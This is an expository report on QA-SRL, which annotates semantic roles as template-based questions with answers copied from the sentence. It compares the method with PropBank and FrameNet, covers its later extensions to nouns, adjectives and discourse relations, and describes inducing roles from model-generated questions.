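# QA-SRL: semantic role labelling as question answering, and its use to test language models

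## Semantic roles and the inventories used to label them

Question-answer driven semantic role labelling, or QA-SRL, records who did what to whom in a sentence. For each verb, a person or a program writes plain questions ("Who bought something?") and answers each one with a phrase from the sentence. He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer (2015) proposed it in *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* as a lighter alternative to an older practice, in which trained annotators attach technical labels from a fixed list. Researchers have since used the question-answer pairs to test whether a language model can write them and whether its internal states already contain the answers. Both uses take most of their ideas from the older practice, so this report describes that practice first.

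### Events and their participants

In the sentence "Chuck bought a car on Thursday", the word "bought" names an event, and linguists call such a word the predicate. Most predicates are verbs, but nouns ("the reduction of debt") and adjectives ("asleep") can also be predicates. The phrases that give the details of the event are its arguments. "Chuck" and "a car" are core arguments because buying, by definition, involves a buyer and a thing bought. "On Thursday" is an adjunct, a phrase of time, place or manner that could attach to almost any event. Below, "argument" includes adjuncts unless the text specifies core arguments.

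A semantic role is the part that an argument plays in an event. In "Chuck bought a car on Thursday", Chuck is the doer (agent), the car is the thing affected (patient or theme), and Thursday is the time. In the passive version, "A car was bought by Chuck on Thursday", "a car" becomes the subject and Chuck moves to a phrase with "by". The event and the roles stay the same, so the subject of a sentence is not always the agent.

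The passive is the most obvious case in which grammatical position does not determine semantic role, but this can also happen in active sentences. *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005) begins with "John broke the window" and "The window broke". The window is the object of the first and the subject of the second, but it is the thing that breaks in both. Objects of the same verb can also have different roles. A sergeant can play taps or play a bugle, and the object is a tune in the first case and an instrument in the second.

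Palmer and colleagues found that in *Wall Street Journal* articles, excluding passives, the subject was the agent-like argument 79% of the time. The figure is a little rough because they defined "agent-like" separately for each verb. A program that knew nothing about meaning and took every subject for the doer would therefore be right about four times in five on active sentences, so a high score on text of this kind may not show that a system understands semantic roles.

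### Semantic role labelling as a task

Semantic role labelling is the job of finding these roles automatically. It has three steps: find the predicates in a sentence, find the arguments of each, and give each argument a label for its role. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Role Labeling*, a survey of the field, credit Daniel Gildea and Daniel Jurafsky with starting the work in 2000, and define the output as a set of triples

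(p, a, r), with p ∈ P, a ∈ A, r ∈ R,

where P holds the possible predicates, A the possible arguments and R the possible role labels. For "Chuck bought a car on Thursday" the triples are (bought, Chuck, agent), (bought, a car, patient) and (bought, on Thursday, time). Some datasets mark the whole phrase as the argument, as here, while others attach the role to a single word in it. QA-SRL works with phrases.

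The triple has to include the predicate because a phrase has a role only in relation to a predicate. In "The ruling could force the company to slash its earnings", shortened from a sentence that Palmer and colleagues discuss, the company is the one forced and also the one that does the slashing.

The predicate P and the argument A come from the sentence, but the role R comes from a list of labels that somebody has to draw up beforehand, along with rules for applying them. The list and its rules are called a role inventory, or annotation schema, and QA-SRL tries to do without one.

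### Two inventories, one sentence

The obvious inventory, a short universal list of roles such as agent, patient, instrument, place and time, is hard to apply consistently. In "The hammer broke the window", the hammer might be an agent, an instrument or a cause, and there is no agreed way to decide. The two best-known projects each found a way around this problem.

PropBank, the project that Palmer and colleagues describe, defined roles separately for each verb instead of using universal ones. It was built on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which linguists had already marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. Each verb has a frame file, a lexicon entry that lists its roles by number. For "kick", Arg0 is the kicker, Arg1 is the thing kicked and Arg2 is the instrument, which defaults to the foot. Arg0 is generally the most agent-like participant and Arg1 the most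 patient-like, but the numbers from Arg2 upwards have no constant meaning across verbs. PropBank used numbers partly to avoid committing to any of the rival theories of roles, and linguists of any school could translate them into their own terms.

When a verb has senses that take different participants, its frame file lists a separate set of roles for each. *PropBank Annotation Guidelines* (Bonial, Babko-Malaya and colleagues, 2010) uses "leave" as an example. "Mary left the room" needs one set of roles (the one leaving, the place left), and "Mary left her daughter-in-law her pearls in her will" needs another (giver, thing given, beneficiary). An annotator must choose the sense before choosing any labels. Adjuncts are simpler because all verbs share one set of tags for them, including ArgM-TMP for time, ArgM-LOC for place and ArgM-MNR for manner. In "Mr. Bush met him privately, in the White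 House, on Thursday", "Mr. Bush" is Arg0, "him" is Arg1, and the three remaining phrases are manner, place and time.

FrameNet, a Berkeley project that grew out of the linguist Charles Fillmore's theory of meaning, describes types of situation schematically in frames. Each frame includes the situation's participants and props, which the project calls frame elements. *FrameNet II* (Ruppenhofer, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cooking frame whose elements include a Cook, Food and a Heating instrument. Words such as "bake", "boil" and "steam" all evoke this frame and share its roles. By 2016 the database held more than 1,000 frames and more than 13,000 lexical units (a lexical unit is a word in one of its meanings).

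Palmer and colleagues use both systems to label two sentences about the same sale, "Chuck bought a car from Jerry for $1000" and "Jerry sold a car to Chuck for $1000".

| Participant | PropBank, "bought" | PropBank, "sold" | FrameNet, either verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck | Arg0 | Arg2 | Buyer |
| the car | Arg1 | Arg1 | Goods |
| Jerry | Arg2 | Arg0 | Seller |
| $1000 | Arg3 | Arg3 | Payment |

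The FrameNet labels come from the 2005 comparison. Later releases give "buy" its own frame, which describes the transaction from the buyer's point of view, and rename the payment Money, as in PreMOn's online copy of the *Commerce_buy* entry.

FrameNet's labels show directly that Chuck ends up with the car in both sentences, whereas a reader of PropBank's labels has to look up "buy" and "sell" to work this out. PropBank's labels show that Chuck in the first sentence and Jerry in the second are both presented as the active party, which FrameNet's labels leave out. Neither system is wrong, but they record different facts about the same sentences, so a score for labelling roles correctly always depends on the set of roles used.

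### What an inventory costs

Before annotators could label sentences for PropBank, the team had to write a lexicon. The lexicon's frame files covered over 3,300 verbs and about 4,500 distinct sets of roles. Palmer and colleagues estimated that each set took 10 to 15 minutes, which comes to roughly 750 to 1,100 hours, though the team could carry over entries for up to 300 verbs from an existing resource. Two people then labelled every verb independently, and a third party settled their disagreements. More than 30 annotators took part, for periods ranging from a few weeks to three years.

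Not all of them were experts. Undergraduates did some of the labelling, and most annotators were comfortable with the task within three days. The expertise sat at either end of the process: a small team of highly trained linguists wrote the frame files and ruled on the disagreements. It paid off in consistency. Palmer and colleagues measured agreement with the kappa statistic,

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

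where P(A) is how often two annotators agree and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. For finding and labelling arguments together, κ was 0.91. Much of that comes from phrases that nobody would take for an argument; among phrases that at least one annotator had marked, the two agreed 84% of the time.

Some of the remaining disagreement shows why the experts were needed. A bullet that lands at someone's feet is Arg1, the thing moved, but a man who lands is Arg0, because he presumably meant to. Adjuncts were harder to label than core arguments. The word "then" can mark a time, a consequence or little more than a pause in conversation, and the PropBank rules require a different tag for each.

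Rules of this kind take many pages to set out. He and colleagues point out that the PropBank guide runs to 89 pages and the FrameNet guide to 119. These counts somewhat overstate the length of the rules, because roughly the last third of the PropBank guide is a manual for the project's software, and the FrameNet guide is as much an account of a dictionary project as a set of instructions. The PropBank guide still has nearly 60 pages on how to label verbs and nouns in English.

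The work of extending the lexicon never quite ends. When PropBank annotators met a verb without a frame file, the 2010 guidelines told them to find a verb with similar grammar and meaning, model the labels on its entry, and file a problem report. New subject matter brings many new words. *PropBank Comes of Age* (Pradhan, Bonn and colleagues, 2022) describes how a project on the records of colon cancer patients required a large expansion of the lexicon, including entries for surgical procedures, diseases, and the prefixes "pre-" and "post-", which are very important in a medical chronology. FrameNet was incomplete in a different way. Its roughly 200,000 annotated sentences are mostly examples chosen to illustrate particular words. According to He and colleagues (2015), the largest body of text with full FrameNet annotation had about 3,000 sentences after decades of work.

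### Answers copied from the text

QA-SRL replaces the role label with a question and uses extractive question answering, in which the answer must be a stretch of words copied from a given text. Given the sentence "Chuck bought a car from Jerry for $1000", the question "Who bought something?" has the extractive answer "Chuck". The question "How many people took part in the sale?" has no extractive answer, because the correct answer, "two", does not appear in the sentence.

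The restriction makes answers easy to check. An extractive answer is a span of the sentence, so a scorer can compare it with a human's answer word by word, without judging whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. Arguments in semantic role labelling are also spans of the sentence, so a question and its answer can stand in for a label and its argument. However, an extractive answer cannot supply information that the sentence leaves unsaid, even if it is obvious to a reader.

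### Language models, briefly

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, that developers train to predict words in text. Depending on the design, it predicts the next word or a word that the developers have blanked out. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights after each prediction to make the right word a little more likely. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and a pre-trained model may never have been trained on role labels.

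Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as sentences whose arguments annotators have marked. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, a model that labels roles well afterwards may have learned to do so from those examples. To test what a model learned from pre-training alone, experimenters can freeze it, meaning they keep its weights fixed.

A frozen model's weights stay the same for every text, but its internal activations vary with the input. These are the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each word (or piece of a word) at each of its many layers. The activations for "Chuck" in "Chuck bought a car" will differ from those for "Chuck" in "A car was sold to Chuck", at least in models that take the surrounding words into account, as all current ones do. To test whether the difference has anything to do with who is buying, experimenters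 train a probe, a small classifier that predicts such information from the activations.

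## How QA-SRL writes a role as a question and an argument as an answer

Before experimenters can test a language model on role questions, they need to settle what counts as a question and what counts as an answer. He and colleagues settled both in 2015. Their annotators received a sentence s with one verb v marked in it, and wrote as many questions as they could that contained v and that some phrase in s answered. The annotation of v is the resulting set of pairs,

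{(q₁, A₁), (q₂, A₂), …, (qₙ, Aₙ)},

where each q is a question and each A holds one or more phrases from s. Each q takes the place of the role label r in the (p, a, r) triples of ordinary semantic role labelling.

Each verb gets its own set of questions, except auxiliaries, such as "has" in "has left". Klein, Mamou and colleagues (2020) explain in *QANom* that the procedure also skips "be" where it only links a subject to a description, so "The car is red" gets no questions.

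### Seven slots

Annotators left to themselves could ask about a verb in endless ways. He and colleagues had them build every question from a template of seven slots, with a list of permitted values for each. According to Michael (2023), in *The Case for Scalable, Data-Driven Theory*, the lists were drop-down menus in a spreadsheet. In the notation of the 2015 paper,

q ∈ WH × AUX × SBJ × TRG × OBJ1 × PP × OBJ2,

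which means that a question consists of one choice from each of the seven lists, in that order.

| Slot | What can go in it | Number of values | May stay empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WH | who, what, when, where, why, how, how much | 7 | no |
| AUX | an auxiliary verb, such as "is", "could" or "isn't" | 36 | yes |
| SBJ | "someone" or "something", as the subject | 2 | yes |
| TRG | a form of the marked verb, such as "building" or "been built" | about 12 | no |
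| OBJ1 | "someone" or "something", as the object | 2 | yes |
| PP | a preposition | about 10 | yes |
| OBJ2 | "someone" or "something" again, or a phrase such as "do something" | 9 | yes |

"Where might something rise from?" fills five of the slots with one word each. "What was someone expected to do?" puts "to" in the preposition slot and "do" in the last one, so the template also handles verbs such as "expect" that take a second action.

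Two of the lists change from sentence to sentence. The forms of the verb come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary. The prepositions are five common ones (by, to, for, with, about) plus any others that occur in the sentence, including pairs such as "out for".

Each of the five optional slots has one more possible value, "empty", so the number of different strings for one verb is

7 × 37 × 3 × 12 × 3 × 11 × 10 = 3,076,920.

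Most of these three million strings are ungrammatical. The auxiliary "did" goes with "build" but not with "built", "building" or "been built", and similar clashes rule out most combinations of auxiliary and verb form. The template also doesn't specify which verbs take an object, so "Who sneezed someone?" fits its slots. He and colleagues cite this as an example of the ungrammatical questions a program can generate from the template. Human annotators wrote only about two and a half questions per verb.

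### The 2018 version

*Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues, 2018) kept the seven slots but revised some of their contents for a much larger corpus. The verb slot now holds a grammatical form, such as present or past participle, instead of the word itself, so "Who blamed someone?" and "Who trusted someone?" have identical slots. The last slot became a miscellaneous one with values that include "somewhere", which lets annotators include the place in questions such as "Who might put something somewhere?"

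FitzGerald and colleagues also wrote a program that completes questions as the annotator types. It uses a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for which symbols can come next in each state. Each state records which slot the annotator has reached and part of the question's grammar so far. After "What did", for example, the verb has to be a plain form such as "appear", so the program doesn't suggest "been appeared". The automaton is non-deterministic, so it can keep several possibilities open at once. This is useful because "What was" might become "What was lost?" or "What was someone expected to do?"

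The program also uses this record of the grammar to suggest whole questions. After an annotator writes "What did someone blame something on?", the record shows that "blame" has a subject, an object and a phrase with "on". The program can then suggest a question about any of these the annotator hasn't asked about yet, such as "Who blamed something on something?" This way, annotators type less and miss fewer arguments.

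### One sentence from start to finish

He et al. illustrate the format with a sentence from Wikipedia: "UCD finished the 2006 championship as Dublin champions ..." The annotator writes one set of questions for the verb "finished" and another for "beating".

For "finished", an annotator might start by asking about the doer, with "who" in the wh-slot, "finished" in the verb slot and "something" in the object slot. The answer is "UCD". To ask about the thing finished, the annotator empties the object slot, because "what" now stands for the object. The question then needs an auxiliary and a subject, which gives "What did someone finish?" Asking about "Dublin champions" requires the preposition "as", which the annotator can select only because it occurs in the sentence. A "how" question covers the rest. The annotator then does the same for "beating". The table shows the complete annotation, without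 the OBJ2 slot, which is empty in every question.

| Answer | WH | AUX | SBJ | TRG | OBJ1 | PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCD | Who | | | finished | something | |
| the 2006 championship | What | did | someone | finish | | |
| Dublin champions | What | did | someone | finish | something | as |
| by beating St Vincents in the final | How | did | someone | finish | something | |
| UCD | Who | | | beat | someone | |
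| in the final | When | did | someone | beat | someone | |
| St Vincents | Who | did | someone | beat | | |

"UCD" occurs once in the sentence but answers a question about each verb, because a reader understands that the same team finished as champions and beat its opponent. The answer to the "how" question contains the whole second event, so an answer for one verb can enclose the answers for another. The phrase "in the final" could equally answer "Where did someone beat someone?" A PropBank annotator would have to consult the rules to choose between the time and place tags, while a QA-SRL annotator uses whichever question sounds natural.

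Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for QA-SRL* describes how the dataset stores questions and answers. Each question is a list of seven slots, with an underscore for each empty one, next to a list of answers. The dataset also records the verb's position in the sentence, to distinguish between repeated uses of the same verb.

### Why the questions say "someone" and "something"

The template requires annotators to refer to all the other participants with placeholders, so they write "Who beat someone?" instead of the more natural "Who beat St Vincents?" The placeholder is there partly because "beat" needs an object.

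The placeholders also let one question label the same role in many sentences. "Who beat someone?" fits any sentence in which one party beats another, and the answer is always the winner, whereas "Who beat St Vincents?" fits only sentences about St Vincents. Michael reports that a QA-SRL question generally corresponds to the same role across many contexts.

Sometimes only a placeholder distinguishes the questions for two roles. In "The hammer broke the window", the hammer answers "What broke something?" In "The window broke", the window answers "What broke?" The placeholder "something" marks the subject as the cause of the breaking rather than the thing that broke.

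Placeholders such as "someone" make a question stilted and hard to understand without its sentence. Michael describes later work in which a program replaces the placeholders with the answers to the other questions, which would turn "Who beat someone?" back into "Who beat St Vincents?"

### One role, several questions

A PropBank role has one label for each sense of a verb, but a QA-SRL role usually has several possible questions. *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (Roit, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two annotators picked the same phrase, "that basin", but one wrote "What might contain something?" and the other wrote "What contains something?" The question can also be active or passive. "Why did someone cut something?" and "Why was something cut by someone?" ask for the same reason.

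Differences of voice are fairly easy to undo because the slots show which voice the annotator used. He et al. give rules for this. In a "who" or "what" question with no subject placeholder, the wh-word stands for the doer if the verb is active ("Who finished something?") and for the thing affected if the verb is passive ("What was finished?").

The rules of He and colleagues go wrong on verbs that behave like "break". Michael gives an example from the 2018 corpus about a plane that avoided bad weather. "The plane" answers both "What was diverting?" and "What was being diverted?" The rules treat it as the doer in the first question and the thing affected in the second, although it has only one role in the event.

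Prepositions cause a different kind of duplication. Roit and colleagues found that the program trained on the 2018 corpus produced both of these for one sentence:

- "Where was someone carried?", with the answer "to reclining chairs"
- "What was someone carried to?", with the answer "reclining chairs"

The preposition has moved from the answer into the question, but the destination is the same. FitzGerald and colleagues mention a similar pair, "Who did someone blame something on?" and "Who was blamed for something?", in which the preposition itself changes. They tried to keep such duplicates out of their corpus by forbidding answers to different questions from overlapping. Roit and colleagues had a third worker compare two people's annotations and delete redundant questions. Models trained on the data can still produce both versions, which makes their output harder to score.

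Conversely, one question can fit two roles. Michael gives the probabilities with which a trained model wrote various questions about the arguments of "give", in a table that uses "something" for both people and things. "What does something give something?" has a probability of 0.21 for the thing given and 0.14 for the recipient, because in English both "a loan" and "the company" can follow the verb directly ("The bank gave the company a loan"). In ordinary QA-SRL, the choice between "who" and "what" would often show which role is meant, but not when the recipient is a company.

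### One question, several answers

An answer in the 2015 format could be any subset of the words in the sentence, even with gaps. FitzGerald and colleagues narrowed this to unbroken spans. They still allowed several spans per question and required annotators to give every correct one. Roit and colleagues give the example "Around 47 people could be arrested, including the councillor", where the question "Who might be arrested?" has the answers "47 people" and "the councillor". Their guidelines told annotators to split independent answers, so "The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)" became two answers, the full name and the abbreviation.

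Pronouns lead to multiple answers too. He and colleagues give the sentence "He claimed losses totaling $42,455 – and the IRS denied them all". The PropBank-style annotation marks only the object, "them", as what was denied, whereas the QA-SRL annotator answered "What was denied?" with both "losses" and "them". A list of answers can therefore contain two different participants, such as the 47 people and the councillor, or the same participant twice, and the format doesn't distinguish these cases.

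When people give only one answer, they may prefer the more informative one. Michael recalls an earlier project that asked crowd workers questions to correct a program's grammatical analyses. One sentence began "Kalipharma is a New Jersey-based pharmaceuticals concern that sells products". Asked "What sells something?", the workers unanimously answered "Kalipharma", though the grammatical subject of "sells" is "that", which refers to "concern". Their answer was right about the meaning but did not identify the grammatical subject, which the project needed.

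### Answers that grammar does not supply

Some QA-SRL answers have no grammatical link to the verb. In one newswire sentence that He and colleagues used, a clarinettist announces that "it was his mother's birthday, so he was going to play" her favourite tune. An annotator wrote "When would someone play something?" and answered "his mother's birthday". The birthday is in a separate clause, and the grammar does not mark it as the time of the playing. A reader infers the time from the word "so" and from knowing what people do on birthdays. PropBank leaves out arguments of this kind, which are called implicit arguments.

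Implicit arguments can give reasons as well as times. Roit and colleagues cite a sentence in which Perry calls for an official's resignation and, "when she did not resign", cuts funding to a program the official ran. The answer to "Why was something cut by someone?" is "she did not resign". The word "when" gives only the time of the cut, and readers infer the reason.

Some inferences are less certain. Another sentence in the 2015 data mentions "a federal measure in June allowing houses to add research fees" to their commissions. The annotator asked "When was something added?" and answered "June". The measure dates from June, but a firm could have added its fees later or never. He et al. (2015) found that inferred answers were typically correct, but annotators can also record a plausible guess, as here.

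Klein and colleagues estimated how common implicit arguments are using dependency trees, which link each word to the word it grammatically depends on. They counted an argument as implicit if none of its words was within two steps of the predicate. By this measure, 29% of the arguments in the QA-SRL data of Roit and colleagues were implicit. The measure is rough and also counts some arguments that grammar supplies. For example, "UCD" would normally be three steps from "beating", by way of "by" and "finished", even though in English the subject of the main clause is regularly also the understood subject of a phrase like "by beating St Vincents".

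Annotators do not find every implicit argument, so a question missing from the human annotation may still be a good one. FitzGerald and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alan Turing published an article in 1950 and proposed in it that machines could be tested for intelligence. None of the crowd workers wrote the question "When did someone propose something?" with the answer "In 1950", but the program trained on their work produced it, and the reviewers accepted it.

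### Free-form questions and proto-roles

Michael, Stanovsky and colleagues (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Question-Answer Meaning Representations*, applied the same idea without the template. In their format, QAMR, annotators wrote questions about all the content words of a sentence, not only the verbs. Each question had to include at least one word from the sentence, and the sentence had to contain an obvious answer. Annotators could not write yes/no questions or repeat questions.

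For a sentence beginning "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board as a nonexecutive director", QAMR annotators asked "How old is Pierre Vinken?" and "What type of director will Vinken be?" QA-SRL has no counterpart to either question, because age and type of director are not arguments of "join". For Vinken's new position, QAMR has "What will he join the board as?", and QA-SRL would have "What will someone join something as?" QAMR annotators could also use words that were not in the sentence, and 38.7% of the questions contained some. For the phrase "Gallup poll", one annotator asked "Who conducted the poll?", which states a relation that the phrase only implies.

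QAMR's free-form questions made the annotation less systematic. Klein and colleagues compared the two styles on 40 nouns that describe events. Template questions captured an average of 2.1 arguments per noun and QAMR questions 1.4, even though three people wrote QAMR questions for each noun and only two wrote template questions. Many of the QAMR questions were about some other word in the sentence. Michael, looking back on both projects, adds that QAMR questions are hard to use in other software without first running them through a grammatical parser. QA-SRL questions already have their grammar marked by the slots.

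In 1991, the linguist David Dowty published a theory of proto-roles that also avoids a long list of roles, but does so by treating "agent" and "patient" as clusters of properties. A participant is more agent-like if it acts deliberately, is aware of what is happening or causes a change, and more patient-like if it undergoes a change or another participant acts on it. Annotators who follow this approach judge which properties each argument has. For "UCD beat St Vincents", they might judge how likely it is that UCD meant to take part.

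Reisinger and colleagues (2015) gave annotators sentences with the predicates and arguments already marked, and had them describe each role with a set of ratings. QA-SRL annotators have to find the arguments themselves, and they describe each role with a question. He and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary. The ratings show how agent-like UCD is, which "Who beat someone?" does not measure, while the question and its answer identify UCD as the winner.

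### Beyond verbs

Events can also appear as nouns, and Klein and colleagues proposed the QANom format for nouns that have a related verb. Given "Thomas has provided different proofs for the existence of God", the annotator takes the related verb "prove" and asks "What has someone proved?" The answer is "the existence of God". The questions have exactly the same form as in QA-SRL, so QANom describes the noun "proofs" in the same way as QA-SRL describes the verb "prove".

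The annotator must first decide whether the noun describes an event. "Organization" does in "the organization of conferences", where the question "What does someone organize?" makes sense, but not in "health care organization". The scheme excludes nouns such as "war", which describe events but have no matching verb.

Noun phrases often leave participants unmentioned, and 43% of QANom arguments were implicit, compared with 29% for verbs by the same measure. Some require considerable inference. In a sentence about the falling British pound and "an increase in exports abroad", the annotation answers the question "Who exports?" with "British", a word that describes the currency.

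For adjectives, Pesahov, Klein and Dagan (2023), in *QA-Adj*, used a template of eight slots and just four types of question. Their example comes from a sentence about the economist Galbraith, who argued that "Keynesian economics were far more relevant for tackling the emerging crises". The questions cover the following:

- the thing described: "What was more relevant for something?" (Keynesian economics)
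- the comparison: "Compared to what was something more relevant?" (monetarist economics, from an earlier clause)
- the domain: "What was something more relevant for?" (tackling the emerging crises)
- the extent: "To what degree was something more relevant?" (far)

Time and place are left for later work. Annotators could also rewrite an answer if copying did not produce a sensible one. For a sentence that compares NASA's budget with the private sector, one answer is "the private sector's budget", which does not appear in the text. This relaxes the QA-SRL rule that answers are copied from the sentence, which makes them easy to check.

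QADiscourse, which Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers relations between events. Klein, Hirsch and colleagues (2022) explain in *QASem Parsing* that annotators choose an opening from a list, such as "In what case", "After what" or "Since when", and complete the question with words from the sentence. For a report that two people "have been recovering in hospital since the attack", the question is "Since when have both been recovering in hospital?" The opening identifies the type of relation, and the list derives from an existing inventory of discourse relations.

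Most nouns don't describe events. In *QA-Noun*, Tseytlin, Roit and colleagues (2025) wrote nine question templates for such nouns, including "Whose [noun]?", "Where is the [noun]?", "What kind of [noun]?" and "What is the [noun] a part of?" Another template, "What is the [property] of the [noun]?", lets annotators fill in the property. For "Valley Ranch is the team's 30-acre practice camp", they can ask for the camp's size ("30-acre") and purpose ("practice"). This open template accounts for nearly a quarter of the arguments in the data.

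The nine templates overlap. For an album from 1971, both "When is the album?" and "What is the year of the album?" are correct. The templates also overlap with QA-SRL. In a sentence about a woman who has written articles, "Whose articles?" and "Who has written something?" have the same answer, so Tseytlin and colleagues removed such duplicates before they counted the facts extracted with the two formats.

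These formats were all designed for English, and the QA-SRL template has slots, such as the one for "did", that reflect how English forms questions. He et al. (2015) hoped that the method would carry over to other languages. According to *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026), all earlier work had covered only English, and the paper sets out to extend the method to other languages.

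## What "no annotation schema" means, and whether ordinary speakers can do without one

He and colleagues proposed QA-SRL as a way to record roles "without predefining an inventory of frames or semantic roles", and researchers still describe it in similar terms. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, which extends the method beyond English, lists as one of its advantages that annotators need neither a predefined set of roles nor a way to translate between sets.

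The word "schema" can mislead here, because people who work with QA-SRL often call it a schema too. Michael does, and *On the Limits of Learning to Actively Learn Semantic Representations* (Koshorek, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) introduces it under the heading "QA-SRL Schema". The paper explains that PropBank annotators pick a role from a fixed set, while QA-SRL annotators compose a question within a fixed structure. "No annotation schema" therefore means that QA-SRL has no list of roles and no lexicon of the roles each verb takes, though it still has rules for writing the questions.

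For the claim to hold, three things have to be true:

- A question can do the work of a role label.
- People with no training in linguistics can write the questions.
- Their questions and answers cover what annotators with a role inventory would have recorded.

The usual reason for doing without an inventory is cost, but Michael adds a scientific one. In most sciences, researchers take measurements and then build theories to explain them, but linguistic annotators usually apply a theory while they collect the data, so its faults end up in the data. For example, annotators disagreed a good deal when choosing from a fine-grained list of word senses, and coarser groups designed to improve agreement lost distinctions that matter for translation into Chinese or Korean. Michael regards QA-SRL questions as closer to plain observation, which would let later researchers draw the categories differently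 for each purpose.

### Question words and PropBank labels

An annotation scheme can drop the role inventory and put nothing in its place. He et al. mention UCCA, whose basic layer uses general labels such as "argument" for every participant. In that layer, "Frogs eat herons" and "Herons eat frogs" have identical annotations, so readers can't tell from the annotation who eats whom. In QA-SRL, the answer to "What eats something?" is "frogs" for the first sentence and "herons" for the second.

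To see how closely the questions follow the roles that linguists assign, He and colleagues had their annotators write questions for 1,241 newswire sentences that already had PropBank labels. Whenever an answer matched a PropBank argument, they recorded the question word and the label. The percentages below come from these counts.

| Question word | Matches | Most common PropBank label | Next most common |
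|---|---|---|---|
| who | 1,974 | Arg0 (80%) | Arg1 (14%) |
| what | 3,563 | Arg1 (70%) | Arg0 (12%) |
| when | 385 | time (89%) | place (3%) |
| how | 310 | manner (35%) | Arg2 (16%) |
| how much | 280 | Arg1 (34%) | Arg2 (26%) |
| where | 214 | place (42%) | Arg2 (23%) |
| why | 162 | purpose (24%) | general adverbial (15%) |

Guessing the most common label for each question word would be right 69% of the time, and always guessing Arg1, the most frequent label overall, would be right 43% of the time.

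The question word is only one of the seven slots, so these figures understate what a whole question conveys. The answer to "Who beat someone?" is Arg0, while the answer to "Who did someone beat?" is Arg1. The choice between "who" and "what" depends on whether the participant is a person, not on the role. This is one reason 414 of the "what" questions have an Arg0 as their answer.

Some of the scatter in the table comes from PropBank, which numbers amounts separately for each verb, so "how much" questions match four different numbered roles. In an example from Palmer and colleagues, revenue "edged up 3.4% to $904 million from $874 million". For the verb "edge", the 3.4% is Arg2, the $904 million is Arg4 and the $874 million is Arg3. A reader has to look these numbers up, but could understand "How much did something edge?" and "What did something edge to?" without help, which He and colleagues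 count in favour of their format.

Questions can also record what the labels leave out. For "Elizabeth Warren decided to run for president", Koshorek and colleagues point out that PropBank marks Warren as the Arg0 of "run", while a QA-SRL annotator writes "Who might run?", which shows that it was still uncertain whether she would run.

QA-SRL's questions are less precise than PropBank's labels for reasons and manner. PropBank has separate tags for cause and purpose, whereas "why" covers both. "How" covers manner, but also instruments, causes and various other things.

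### Recovering a list of roles from the questions

A harder objection is that questions are not canonical, so different questions can represent the same role. Suppose a researcher wants to find every recipient in a million sentences about giving. In PropBank, they can search for the Arg2 of "give", but in QA-SRL they have to know that "What is given something?" and "What does something give something to?" are both answered by the recipient.

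Roit and colleagues reply that this may matter less for neural networks than for a database search, because a network that reads the two questions in context should represent them similarly, but they do not test this. *Inducing Semantic Roles Without Syntax* (Michael and Zettlemoyer, 2021) addresses the objection by using a program to work out the roles from the questions.

Their method relies on the fact that a participant's role limits the questions it can answer. The recipient of a gift can answer both questions above, while the giver can answer neither. Two arguments that could answer the same range of questions therefore probably have the same role. The program finds such arguments in three steps:

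1. Michael and Zettlemoyer trained a neural network on the 2018 QA-SRL corpus to write a question for a given verb and answer. For each argument in a new text, they recorded the probabilities that the network gave to many possible questions, instead of keeping only the most likely one.
2. They simplified the questions by removing tense, negation and words such as "might", and by changing "who" and "someone" to "what" and "something". "Who might have given something?" becomes "What gives something?"
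3. For each verb separately, the program sorted the arguments into groups with similar probabilities.

In the notation of the paper, an argument x of a predicate p may consist of several spans s. Its score for each simplified question q is the average probability over those spans,

φ(x) = (1/|x|) Σ_{s∈x} P(q | p, s).

The program then looks for the grouping C of all the arguments X that gives the lowest value of

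L(C) = −log P(X | C) − λ log P(C) + (number of clashes).

The first term is low when the arguments within each group have similar question probabilities, which favours many small groups. The second is low when there are few groups, and the number λ sets the balance between the two terms. Two arguments clash when they belong to the same occurrence of a verb and are put in the same group, since a sentence rarely has, say, two givers for one act of giving.

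For "give", the program produced five groups. Three closely match PropBank's core roles, with 98% of one group being Arg0, 98% of another Arg1 and 94% of the third Arg2. The other two are mixtures of adjuncts. One contains mostly answers to "when" and "how" questions, and the other contains answers to "why" questions.

Michael and Zettlemoyer tested the method on all verbs using PropBank's text. They gave the program the arguments that PropBank's annotators had marked, without the labels, and then compared its groups with the labels using two measures. Purity is the percentage of arguments that have the most common label in their group. Collocation is the percentage of arguments that are in the group with the most arguments of their label. Putting every argument in one group would give perfect collocation but poor purity, and the reverse would happen if each argument had its own group. F1,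 the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are high.

| Method | Purity | Collocation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-SRL questions | 80.9 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| QA-SRL questions, with word lists | 85.4 | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| Grammatical relations marked by linguists | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| The same, with word lists and a rule for passives | 87.3 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Best earlier method, with linguists' grammar | 88.7 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
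| Best earlier method, with automatic grammar | 81.9 | 76.6 | 79.2 |

The word lists contain 83 phrases such as "not", "would" and "however". PropBank gives these phrases their own labels, but no QA-SRL question asks for them, so the network produced nonsense questions for them. Michael and Zettlemoyer put the phrases into separate groups by a simple lookup. Without this lookup, grouping by questions scores slightly below the best earlier method that used linguists' grammar. The lookup raises it above every competitor, but the best of them, which also had the lookup, is only two points behind.

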